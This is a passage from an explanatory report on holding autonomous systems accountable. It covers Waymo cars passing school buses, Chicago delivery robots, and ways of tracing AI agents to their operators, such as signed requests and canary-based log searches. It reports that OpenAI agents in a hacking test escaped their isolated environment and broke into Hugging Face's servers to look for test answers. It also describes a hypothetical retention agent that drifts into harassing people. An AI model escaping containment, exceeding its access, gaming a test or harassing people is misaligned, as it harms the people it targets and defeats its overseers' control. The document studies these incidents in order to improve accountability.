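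In early December, the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session with seven of the district's buses, which came from different manufacturers. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that there were "another two or three violations" afterwards.

One case resulted from a human's mistake rather than the cause given in the recall. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

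The recalled software fault does not explain some earlier violations either. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025 (Education Week, 2026), but the faulty software was not released until August. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone counted 19 violations in the first three months of school. Some of Austin's cases may not have led to a citation, or Waymo may have attributed them to something else. Ezell and colleagues warned that the same harmful action can have several causes. The district had complained about cars passing buses, and they continued to do so after one cause was corrected.

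On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This could be true even if incidents had become much rarer, because the period after the correction was several times as long as the period between the faulty release and the correction. The total number of incidents would help show whether they had, but NHTSA marked it as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

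Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If Austin's cameras were still running normally, about eight months without a ticket would suggest real progress, even allowing for the summer holidays. The violations continued after the first correction, but they may have stopped, or nearly stopped, after later corrections.

It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars were ever worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. By the time of NewsNation's report, the district had issued more than 6,700 school bus citations to all drivers since August and had recorded 19 violations by Waymo, or roughly one for every 350 citations. A fair comparison would use how often each car encounters a stopped school bus rather than miles driven, since most driving doesn't take place near one. NHTSA asked Waymo how often its cars do.

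Austin's cameras seem to have changed how human drivers behave. The district's transport director said illegal passes have fallen from 10,000 to 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000, with fewer repeat offenders. Because Waymo's cars share their software, an early warning could have helped to correct them all at once. The district could have given that warning in September if someone had been checking who was getting the tickets.

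### Chicago's delivery robots

Chicago had much less reliable evidence. The city approved a trial of delivery robots in 2022. Coco Robotics started there in December 2024, and Serve Robotics started in 14 neighbourhoods in September 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). The robots share the pavements with pedestrians, wheelchairs and pushchairs.

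Josh Robertson, a resident of the North Side, petitioned the city to pause the programme, release its findings on safety and disabled access, hold a public hearing and set clear rules. People could also describe incidents on the petition's website, *Chicago sidewalks are for people*. By 8 December 2025, more than 2,350 people had signed and over 350 had reported an incident. The number who had reported one passed 900 in February, according to the website. Chicago Gust reported more than 4,000 signatures by late March, from more than 55 ZIP codes.

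These reports included collisions with people, pets and cyclists, blocked pavements and interference with emergency vehicles. Some people wrote about their concern over surveillance rather than an incident. People came to the website because they opposed the programme or were considering it, and the petition had no obvious way to check what they wrote. The 900 entries therefore show that many residents had grievances, but can't be used to estimate how often the robots caused harm.

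In 2025, Coco and Serve reported a handful of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 miles, according to Government Technology. If a handful means five, that is one incident per 6,000 miles. The petition's first 350 entries over the same distance would be one per 86 miles, about seventy times the companies' rate. A company might not count a robot that forces a wheelchair user to turn back, and a resident might report the same robot every morning. The true rate of serious incidents is probably between these two rates, but neither source is enough for a good estimate.

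In December 2025, three years after approving the robots, the city added a category for robot complaints to its 311 system. Residents' pressure may well have been the reason, since the change came a few weeks after the petition began and the local news covered it. However, Smart Cities Dive reported that city officials had already planned in 2022 to consider 311 complaints when they evaluated the trial.

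Two robots crashed into bus shelters within days of each other in March 2026. A Serve robot broke through a glass wall, and the company sent people to clean up. On 24 March, a Coco robot hit another shelter, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. Videos of both crashes went viral. Mayor Brandon Johnson responded that the trial was "serving its purpose" by showing the city what worked and what needed improvement.

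404 Media reported in *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere* that a few weeks before the first crash, a politician who represents part of Chicago had said he would not allow the robots into his district. This changed more for people who live there than anything the city had done. The programme continued elsewhere. The city's transport and consumer-protection departments review monthly reports from both companies, WBEZ reported, and the trial will end in May 2027 unless the City Council extends it.

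The next widely shared video came from Becca Ostien, who filmed several Coco robots crowded together on a pavement while she was out running on 31 August 2026. Her caption, "run route was crowded this morning", was not a complaint, but by 3 September the video had gone viral and residents were using it to vent about blocked pavements, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026).

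Coco told ABC7 Chicago (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026) that a deployment error had made several robots change route at once as they left their station. The company apologised and said that its staff had cleared the cluster within minutes and that it had since corrected the routing and added safeguards. If this account is right, Coco used its own monitoring to deal with the immediate problem before the video spread. Coco presumably apologised and explained the error because of the publicity, but it might have changed the routing anyway, since robots that get in one another's way also deliver food late.

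Neither that report nor ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) mentioned any action by the city. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked the fix. The cameras in Austin would have recorded another violation, but catching a repeat in Chicago would again depend on somebody walking past while it was happening.

### A school district and a lone pedestrian

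Anthony Jonas tripped over a delivery robot in Chicago and hit his eyelid on the robot's visibility flag. He told The Washington Times (2025) that he needed urgent care and stitches, and he was left with a scar. Government Technology later described what appears to be the same accident. A 33-year-old man said he had tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. A Serve representative responded that the person had "simply walked away."

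Both accounts could be true, since a person can walk away from an accident and then go to a doctor. But an injured pedestrian has little chance to collect evidence, and the company holds any footage the robot recorded. A pedestrian who calls the phone number on the robot's label, if there is one, is asking the company to search for evidence against itself.

The Austin district had its own evidence. Its cameras recorded each car even when the bus driver noticed nothing, and the licence plates identified the owner. The district could issue fines, and it had lawyers and its own police force. Its police and other officials met Waymo every month. The city's police also attended and used the meetings to raise other problems, such as cars disregarding officers' directions. Most importantly, the district could show that the same thing had happened 19 times. If it had had only one video, Waymo could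 have treated the incident as an oddity, as it did at first in Atlanta.

Yet the district did not get the one immediate restriction it requested, and it checked its own footage only because of one person's video. The bystander in Atlanta and the runner in Chicago both got results by attracting press coverage, which would be much harder for someone with a minor injury and no video. Cities could help such people by requiring robot companies to preserve footage whenever someone reports where and roughly when an incident happened, and to let city investigators see it.

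## Tracing an agent to the people who run it

A delivery robot usually carries its company's name, but someone who gets an abusive message from an AI agent may have only an account name and a time. The vendor whose model the agent calls knows its customer's account but can't see who received the message. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a customer-retention agent that learns guilt-inducing messages reduce cancellations and gradually turns to harassment. The person it harasses doesn't know which vendor to ask. Chocron and colleagues argue that even the right vendor would have no efficient way to find the responsible session among all those running at the same time.

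Human attackers are hard to trace for the same reasons. Investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, network logs, payments and court orders. Chocron and colleagues worry that agents may cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them, because every case needs its own investigation across several organisations.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection

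In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company had much better evidence than an ordinary bystander would have. It had recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack and used an AI model to turn them into a timeline within hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains how the agents got in and what they reached. But the company did not know who was running the agents or which model powered them.

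The agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains that the company had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might store answers to the test, and compromised parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. The two companies took another week to make the connection:

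- On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity linked to one of its tests. Nothing yet suggested a connection to Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.
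- Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the attack. Its own investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July. Willison's favourite detail was that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it requested the cancellation of credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled because of the attack.

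The circumstances were unusually favourable for tracing the agents. OpenAI ran them, hosted the models, had the records and cooperated once it understood what had happened. Yet on 17 July OpenAI was asking the victim whether OpenAI might be a victim too. It had also missed an earlier warning. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious network activity to the same type of test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

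Some credentials, a server name and a storage account appeared in both companies' records, which connected the two investigations. Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI from the server name alone, although it is unclear whether anyone there had recognised it. Proposals for tracing agents try to ensure that such a shared item exists, either by attaching it to the agent before it acts or by giving the agent something distinctive to read afterwards.

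### Identifying agents in advance

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes an agent ID as a container for information about one running copy of an agent, with its own user, history and tools. The ID could include certificates stating what data the agent collects, which tools it can use and how much it may do without supervision. To link the agent to its operator, somebody has to check who the operator is and attach that identity to the agent or its actions.

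For example, the identifier of a hotel-booking agent might contain a serial number, the name of the company hosting the agent, a certificate limiting it to purchases under $500, and a reference that only a registrar could match to its user. (This example is invented.)

The system that companies have begun to use is much simpler. It is called Web Bot Auth, and it lets a website check which service sent a request. Websites have traditionally relied on a text label that any program can copy and on the sender's IP address, which cloud companies share among customers and reassign. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes the newer method, which works like this:

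1. The service running the agent creates two linked cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. Whenever the agent requests something from a website, the service uses the private key to sign the request. It adds an expiry time and the address of the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. A company that handles traffic for the website, such as Cloudflare, can do this instead.
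4. If the signature is valid, the website knows which domain the request came from, and can log, limit or block requests from that domain.

Each service makes its own keys; no public authority issues them the way a state issues licence plates. Cloudflare requires the service to register its keys before it will treat the traffic as verified. When an agent works for individual users, the platform hosting it signs the requests and must follow Cloudflare's policy, according to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*. Cloudflare therefore decides which agents many websites will recognise, and it also sells those websites tools for managing agents.

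A valid signature identifies the service but not the user. Google's agent signs as "agent.bot.goog" for everyone who uses it. Amazon's platform for running agents signs with one key for the whole service, though Amazon plans to add keys for individual customers. Knowing the service would still help a website owner a great deal, because the owner could take a complaint about an otherwise unknown visitor to a named company with account records.

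The signature also goes to the website, not to its users. If an agent posted an insulting comment on GitHub, GitHub could check the signature, but the person insulted wouldn't see any sign of it unless GitHub displayed a label. Even GitHub might have incomplete evidence. The signature has to cover the domain the agent contacted, but it covers the content of a post only if the agent also signs a digital fingerprint of that content. Without the fingerprint, the signature shows that a service contacted GitHub at a certain time, but not what it posted.

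Web Bot Auth has been adopted quickly for a new internet standard, but adoption is far from complete. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025. On 1 September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, took it on as an official project, though not as a finished standard. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google calls its use experimental, signs only some requests and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses as their main method. Visa and Mastercard have worked with Cloudflare to build payment systems for agents based on Web Bot Auth.

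Several groups are trying to fill the gaps. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out principles on behalf of NIST, the American standards agency. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) lists at least eight organisations working on technical standards for AI and finds less duplication than one might expect between the two she examined. At an IETF meeting in November, participants discussed how existing login standards blur the difference between software and one running copy of it. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what a website needs to know when an agent creates a second agent to do part of a task.

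Cloudflare has started to address the problem of many users sharing one agent. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that since November its customers have been able to use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one abusive user without blocking the agent's other users. Judging from its name, the ID is presumably a code that stands for a user's account without revealing it. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take its ideas to standards bodies, but did not name the members.

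These methods depend on agents announcing themselves. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent* that some agents work inside a person's own browser, where a website may be unable to tell them from the person. He advises organisations to check signatures where they exist, and to put safeguards on important actions whoever seems to be taking them, such as spending caps, extra confirmation and a way to undo the result. These safeguards could have helped the traveller whose seat an agent cancelled, but they wouldn't have identified the agent.

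Because signing is voluntary, it will probably spread fastest among companies whose agents buy things, and those companies are already the easiest to find. The bystanders who most need an identifier, such as people targeted by an anonymous hobbyist's agent, may be the least likely to get one.

### Tracing an agent after the harm

Chocron and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require the agent to carry an identifier or its operator to register in advance. It applies to agents that use a hosted model, and it relies on the fact that such an agent has to pass much of what it reads to the vendor. The method has five steps:

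1. The victim reports the incident to an authorised body, which might be the police, a platform's abuse team or a network provider.
2. That body puts a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read, and records when the agent reads it.
3. It sends the signal and a narrow range of times to each participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches the model calls it logged during that period and ranks the sessions that match.
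5. The vendor reviews the matches. It can then warn the customer, restrict the account, or pass the results to the authorised body for further investigation.

Suppose that the customer-retention agent keeps sending someone messages through a chat service. The recipient complains, and with their permission the service's abuse team adds a line to the conversation: "My return number is RMA-7T4Q19." The agent reads it at 14:03 and sends it to its model in order to write an answer, so the code appears in the vendor's log. The abuse team asks several vendors to search for the code between 14:02 and 14:05. One of them finds it in a single session and traces that session to a marketing company's account. The vendor can now contact the company, and the abuse team never has to see anyone else's conversations. (The code comes from Chocron and colleagues, but the rest of the example is invented.)

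A match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If each of the last six characters can be any letter or digit, there are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible codes. Even if a million other sessions in those three minutes each contained a random code of the same kind, the chance that any of them matched would be about 1 in 2,200.

In the experiments, the search found every code that reached the model. Some codes were lost earlier, because many agents process what they read before the model receives it. Speech-recognition software may transcribe a code incorrectly, and an agent may shorten a web page or summarise an old conversation. Codes in visible text usually survived. When a language model first extracted the useful parts of a web page, each visible code with plotted results still reached the agent's model more than 60% of the time.

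### Signals without a code

For agents that might lose a code, Chocron and colleagues use a combination of ordinary properties instead. A caller might sound angry, keep returning to one topic and tell long anecdotes. None of these is unusual alone, but few callers do all three at the same time. The authorised body secretly picks several properties from a longer list and works them into the conversation. The vendor then uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise these properties, to look for sessions with enough of them.

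The list for conversations had 30 properties, which gives 142,506 possible combinations of five. However, the vendor can't require all five to be found, since the classifier sometimes misses one. Requiring fewer finds more of the right sessions but also more of the wrong ones, as these results show. The last column, which is not from the paper, applies the false-match rate to 10,000 unrelated sessions.

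| What the agent read | Properties used | Matches required | Right session found | False-match rate | Innocent sessions matched per 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversation | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Conversation | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 |
| Web page | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Web page | 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 200 |
| Hacking exercise | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

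Even with a detection rate of 96%, a vendor with 10,000 sessions in the search window would get about 150 false matches along with the right one, so more than 99% of the accounts on its list would be innocent. Chocron and colleagues present the output as a list for staff to review, which is reasonable, but suspending everyone on it would be indefensible. They recommend that vendors set stricter requirements when a false match would have serious consequences.

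Repeating the test could shorten the list. If the authorised body used five new properties an hour later and false matches happened independently, about two innocent sessions would match both times, since 10,000 × 0.015² = 2.25. The right session would have a 93% chance of matching both times (0.964²). The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a person whose writing naturally has many of these properties would be more likely to match twice. The agent would also have to keep talking for an hour.

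The results may be somewhat optimistic. A language model wrote the test conversations, and the false-match rate for hacking exercises came from only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more material and may have raised the detection rate. Chocron and colleagues did not test the method on a vendor's real traffic. They found that it is less reliable when an operator actively tries to avoid identification, so it is best suited to identifying careless operators.

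### Cases that tracing would miss

The tracing protocol does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own computers, because there is no vendor whose logs anyone could search. Running a model this way is no longer difficult. Hugging Face's investigators did it with an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, because the safety filters on commercial models had blocked their requests.

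The authorised body can still trace an agent whose operator uses several vendors, because it sends its request to every participating vendor and needs an answer only from the one whose model read the signal. That vendor could identify an account even if it had handled only a small part of the agent's work, but it couldn't explain everything the agent had done. A vendor outside the scheme could also hold the only useful record.

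Tracing also has to happen before the vendor deletes its logs, which it may do after only a month. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that someone could compromise an agent so gradually that nobody notices within that time. Amendments have also postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Retention periods matter less for a bystander who complains the same day than for one who discovers months later that an agent altered a record.

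The incident may already be over. If an agent sends one message and never returns, the authorised body has to guess where it will go next and leave a signal there. A wrong guess means nobody finds the agent, but it doesn't lead to a false accusation. Leaving a signal would be practical for an agent that harasses the same person every day or works through a company's list of employees, but hopeless for most single encounters.

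Chocron and colleagues define a canary broadly enough that some of these cases might be traceable. Their definition includes any long enough passage that the agent read and that is unique within the search period, even if nobody planted it. A volunteer who rejected an agent's code may have written a sentence that no one else wrote that minute, and GitHub would have recorded the time. A vendor that still had the logs could search for that sentence. Vendors' logs also contain the model's answers, so a search for the exact words of an agent's blog post might work too, although the protocol doesn't use answers. Bystanders should therefore keep exact copies, with times, of what they and the agent wrote to each other.

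The protocol probably would not have solved the Hugging Face case much sooner. The agents had read plenty of distinctive material there that a vendor could have searched for, including four private code repositories. But they were running inside OpenAI's research environment, and one of the two models was an unreleased prototype, so a search of only customers' accounts would have found nothing. Vendors would need to include their own tests in the search.

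### Whether a public number can protect a private name

People have legitimate reasons to use agents anonymously. Flanagan's examples include someone who needs help with websites because of a disability, someone looking for work without their current clients knowing, and someone managing an illness. An agent's requests can reveal more than ordinary browsing. A person who visits several airline websites might be going anywhere, but the instructions to an agent might mention a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the person's employer must not know about. Flanagan worries most about identifiers that would let different services link a person's activities.

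Public names could also expose operators to harassment. An operator whose agent misbehaves because of an honest mistake could receive thousands of angry messages, as MJ Rathbun's operator might have without anonymity. If somebody copied an identifier or misread a log, the messages would go to a person who had done nothing. Bystanders could suffer too, because many people use agents, and someone who complains about one agent may later run another.

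*Infrastructure for AI Agents* argues that linking an agent to an identity doesn't have to make the identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. It could also confirm that a real person is responsible for the agent without naming them. The paper compares this to licence plates, which everybody can see but only a registry can connect to an owner. Drones in the United States similarly broadcast an identifier that anyone nearby can receive, while the aviation regulator holds the owner's registration.

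This answers the fear of harassment well, because a bystander who wants an agent to stop doesn't usually need its operator's name. The intermediary could forward the complaint, as Strahilevitz's call centre would have done with complaints about drivers, and neither side would learn who the other was. Someone who wanted compensation would still need the name, but could ask a court for it. The intermediary would have to protect its records well, since a leak would expose everyone in them at once.

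The drone comparison also shows that a scheme can expose people without naming them. Many American drones broadcast the location of the person flying them, which may be enough for an angry neighbour to find that person. An agent's identifier could create the same problem if it came with details about the user's employer, city or task. To protect the operator, the public part would have to contain little more than the number and a way to complain.

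Even a bare number does not solve the problem that worries Flanagan. If an agent shows the same number to a pharmacy, a landlord and a recruitment website, the three can combine their records into a profile of one person. They may then work out the person's name from a delivery address or a payment. Licence plates carry this risk too, but someone has to see the car or put up a camera, whereas every website an agent visits would record the number automatically.

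Fortune (2026) describes a Cloudflare service, introduced in August, that gives users a permanent web address as an identity for their agents. Users can remain pseudonymous, but if an agent showed the same address everywhere, its visits would be easy to link. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reports that browser makers are also working with Cloudflare on PACT, a protocol meant to verify legitimate traffic without tracking users. PACT could help a website decide whether to let an agent in, but a bystander would still need an authorised body to have some way of tracing a harmful act to the person responsible.

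Tracing afterwards has the advantage that people whose agents cause no trouble never have to identify themselves to the websites they visit. But it also reduces privacy, because the vendor has to keep everyone's conversations long enough to search them, and false matches would lead its staff to review innocent customers' accounts. Chocron and colleagues would limit requests to authorised bodies, record each one for auditing and keep the search inside the vendor. Those safeguards would prevent a stranger from using the system to find out who runs an agent they dislike, but a bystander would also have to persuade one of those bodies to take the case.

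A partial solution for identifiers is to give each agent a different number on every website. Only the intermediary would know that the numbers belonged to the same agent. A complaint could still reach the operator, but the pharmacy and the landlord could no longer match their records by number. The websites also couldn't pool their complaints on their own, so if fifty of them each had one complaint about the same agent, only the intermediary would be able to notice.

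## Why most incidents go unreported and whose are missed

Even if someone could trace every agent, a complaint system would still depend on people complaining, and experience with the truck placards suggests that few do. Besides Sysco's total for 1998, Strahilevitz obtained figures for three smaller fleets from Driver's Alert.

| Fleet | Vehicles | Reports | Period | Reports per vehicle per year |
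|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sysco | 3,000 | 435 | 12 months | 0.15 |
| Sonic Express | 1,330 | 260 | 5 months | 0.47 |
| Northern Beverage | 98 | 14 | 5 months | 0.34 |
| Mass Construction | 20 | 8 | 5 months | 0.96 |

Nobody counted the bad driving, so these figures don't show what share of it people reported. If each truck had endangered or annoyed another motorist once a week, callers would have reported about 0.3% of the incidents involving Sysco and 0.9% of those involving Sonic Express. Insurers still reported fewer crashes in fleets with placards, so a programme might help even if it gets very few calls.

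Like a Kenyan passenger who speaks up, a caller bears the whole burden of a report that mostly helps others. Economists call such a report a public good. In the 1990s, the burden included airtime charges and the danger of reaching for a phone on the road. If a report takes ten minutes and has a one in ten chance of saving 200 people, including the reporter, a minute each, the expected saving is 20 minutes. The report is therefore worth making, but the reporter's own share of the saving is only six seconds.

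Some people report anyway. Strahilevitz thought those who reported bad drivers mostly wanted to punish the driver or protect others. Over three months, the California Highway Patrol logged nearly 2,000 calls about aggressive driving on San Diego's freeways, although no programme had asked for them. When Maryland invited motorists to report aggressive drivers by dialling #77 in 1995, the line received up to 200 calls a day. On eBay, people left feedback on half of all transactions, even though the buyer and seller would probably never deal with each other again. eBay made leaving feedback easy and reminded users after every sale. Bystanders who meet an AI agent get no reminder, and many don't know whose agent it is.

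### Measuring what people don't report

A neighbourhood that makes few complaints may have few problems, or its residents may rarely report them. Telling these apart normally requires an independent count of the problems. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg found a way to do it using only the reports in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022). They analysed 223,416 requests about street trees that the public made to New York's parks department through the city's 311 system between June 2017 and June 2020.

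The method relies on duplicate reports. The city learns from the first report of a dangerous tree that the problem exists, but not how long it has existed. It can then count how many other people report the same tree before an inspector arrives. If several report it within days, people in that area report such problems readily, and the first report probably came quickly too. If nobody else calls for months, the problem may have gone unreported for months before the first call.

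For problems of one type in one area, the reporting rate is

λ = *R* / *T*,

where *R* is the number of repeat reports and *T* is the total time the problems remained open after their first reports. Liu and colleagues stopped the clock when the city inspected or worked on the tree, or after 100 days. They removed repeat calls from the same person. They also left the first report out of *R*, since every problem in the data has one by definition and counting it would make people seem keener to report than they are.

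Suppose ten problems stay open for a combined 40 weeks after their first reports and attract 20 more reports. The reporting rate, λ, is then 0.5 reports per problem per week. If people report independently and the rate stays constant, the average wait for a first report is 1/λ, or two weeks. The chance that nobody reports a problem lasting *t* weeks is e^(−λ*t*), so a problem that lasts one week has an e^(−0.5), or about 61%, chance of going unreported.

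In a second neighbourhood where people report at three times the rate, the probability that a week-long problem goes unreported is e^(−1.5), or about 22%. If each neighbourhood had 100 such problems, the city would hear of about 39 in the first and 78 in the second. It might then send twice as many inspectors to the second, although both had the same number of problems.

In New York, Liu and colleagues found that people in downtown Manhattan reported problems at about three times the rate of people in parts of Queens, even after accounting for the type and seriousness of the problem. Manhattan's overall rate was about twice that of Queens.

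| Problem with an average-sized tree | Average wait for a first report, Manhattan | Average wait for a first report, Queens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Damage involving roots, sewers or pavements | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People reported problems sooner when they were more serious. Reporting rates were also higher in areas that were richer, whiter, more densely populated or had more graduates. An increase of one standard deviation in the white share of the population went with a 5.8% higher reporting rate, and the same increase in population density went with a rate about 8% higher. Each difference is modest, but they add up across neighbourhoods that differ in several ways, and density did not account for the others. Neighbourhoods with higher reporting rates also tended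 to have slightly fewer recorded problems per tree, so the city could not have identified the neighbourhoods where people under-report just by counting complaints.

Slow reporting adds to delays in the city's response. Problems with the most dangerous trees were typically fixed within 2 days of starting in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens. Liu and colleagues found broadly similar reporting patterns in more than 900,000 reports from Chicago, though some links with demographics differed. They also note that in India, marginalised groups tend to rely on formal channels more than dominant groups, who have informal ones. The people who stay silent may therefore differ from place to place.

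The estimates depend on people reporting independently. A neighbour who knows that somebody has already called may not bother, which would make the reporting rate look too low, while a viral post could make it look too high. The city must also recognise which reports concern the same tree. In New York's data, more problems had no repeat reports than the simple formula predicted, so Liu and colleagues let the model treat about 66% of the problems as ones that would attract none during the period. If some of these were in places that hardly anyone passes, the true waits may be longer than those in the table. However, the researchers also checked their method against storm damage, for which they knew roughly when the problems began.

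Chicago could try this method on delivery robots, since its 311 system now has a category for them. A robot that breaks down and blocks a pavement for an afternoon is much like a fallen branch, because many people pass it and any of them might call. But a robot that knocks into someone and drives on may be gone before anyone else sees it. The method doesn't work for private harms either. If an agent sends one person an abusive message, only that person can report it.

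### Making it easier to report

Online platforms can put a report button beside offensive content, but few people use it. In research by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, six in ten internet users had seen something potentially harmful in the previous four weeks, but only two in ten had reported the last such item they saw.

Ofcom's *Nudging users to report potentially harmful online content* describes an experiment on whether design makes a difference. Ofcom built an imitation video platform and recruited a representative sample of adults who used such platforms. Each person browsed six clips, half of them potentially harmful. Ofcom randomly assigned people to one of three designs:

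| Design | Participants who reported anything |
|---|---:|
| Report option hidden behind a "…" menu | 2% |
| Report flag visible on the main bar | 6% |
| Visible flag, plus a prompt to report after a dislike or comment | 22% |

Up to 27% of participants clicked "dislike" on the harmful videos, so the low figure for the hidden option was not due to indifference. Many people objected to what they saw but didn't report it, like the motorists who swore at the driver behind them in McGarva and Steiner's experiment. The prompt worked by reaching people just after they had shown they were unhappy. Ofcom had expected a smaller effect, and did not find that the additional reports were less accurate.

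The effect outside the study would probably be smaller. People who know they are in a study may report more because they think they ought to, and Ofcom did not test whether people would start ignoring the prompt after seeing it every day. But participants were randomly assigned to the designs, so this is better evidence than most of what exists on reporting. Verian, the research firm that ran Ofcom's trials, found that a short interactive tutorial also increased reporting.

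On real platforms, people still have to search for the report option. *Available but Not Usable* (2026) tested the usability of safety settings on four social media platforms with teenagers. Finding the report option was harder than completing the remaining steps, which were fairly similar across platforms. One participant said, "report also? No, I can't find it," before discovering it in a menu. On Instagram, people who completed a report then had to choose separately whether to keep seeing the post.

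Easier reporting has limits. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes a trial with 100,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, in which a filter hid offensive comments only after somebody had reported them. It reduced views of offensive comments by just 12%. A system that relies on reports can't protect people who see a comment before anyone reports it, and it misses comments that nobody reports.

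Platforms could adapt Ofcom's prompt for AI agents by asking users who block an account, reject a piece of code or mark a message as spam whether an agent was responsible and whether it did any harm. GitHub or an email provider could do this without knowing which accounts belong to agents. The prompt would not help a website owner whose server an agent has overwhelmed, because the agent never went through a platform that could display it.

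Whether hearing back makes people report again is much less certain. In Research Live's *One in six young people flag harmful content online*, the most common reason young people gave Ofcom for not reporting, at 29%, was that they saw no need to do anything. Another 21% thought reporting would make no difference, and 12% did not know what to do or whom to tell. A reply might persuade some of the 21% to report, but it would not persuade the others. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag social media posts, suggests that they may flag more if platforms respect their time and effort. It proposes a dashboard or a monthly summary showing what happened to each report. This is a sensible idea, but the study did not test it.

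Platforms can also acknowledge a report without acting on it. Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds* uses an Ofcom survey to compare children's experiences before and after new British safety rules took effect. Platforms became more than twice as likely to tell a child they would look into a report, but removed the content less often. The survey can't show whether the rules caused either change, and perhaps children had begun to report milder material. Still, a child who gets a reply and then sees the same video again has little reason to report the next one.

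### Harms that nobody connects to an agent

Buttons and replies only help people who know that something has gone wrong. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how incidents reach public databases, and a bystander's report must follow a similar path. A record of the harm also has to survive, and the database has to pick up the report and decide that it is in scope. For a bystander, the hardest step may be recognising that AI was involved. Someone who gets a rude email from an agent with a human name will probably assume that a person wrote it, and may complain about the wrong person.

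Harm that an agent spreads thinly over many people is also easy to miss. An agent that wastes one minute of 100,000 people's time wastes almost 1,700 hours in total, but none of them has lost enough to make a report worthwhile. If one in a thousand complained anyway, there would be about 100 complaints. That would be plenty for a single recipient, but if people sent them to fifty different websites and companies, each would get two and probably ignore both. (These numbers are invented.)

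The operator may not notice such harm either, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. It cites a study in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Those people may well have been engineers or paying customers, who can notice a fault much more easily than a bystander can. It is also unclear how to count such harm, since 100,000 lost minutes could be one incident or 100,000.

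Slow harms have a similar problem, because there may never be a single reportable event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 recorded incidents involving children and AI, and warns that the records probably undercount emotional dependence and subtle persuasion. All the records came through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none contained a child's own account.

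Some harms have no human witness. The Austin bus drivers did not report Waymo's cars, and the school district found the violations only because cameras had recorded them. An agent that copies files from a badly monitored server may leave no sign the owner would see. Someone has to review the records of what agents did, or the operator has to disclose it, because a better complaint form can't uncover these cases.

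### How press coverage selects incidents

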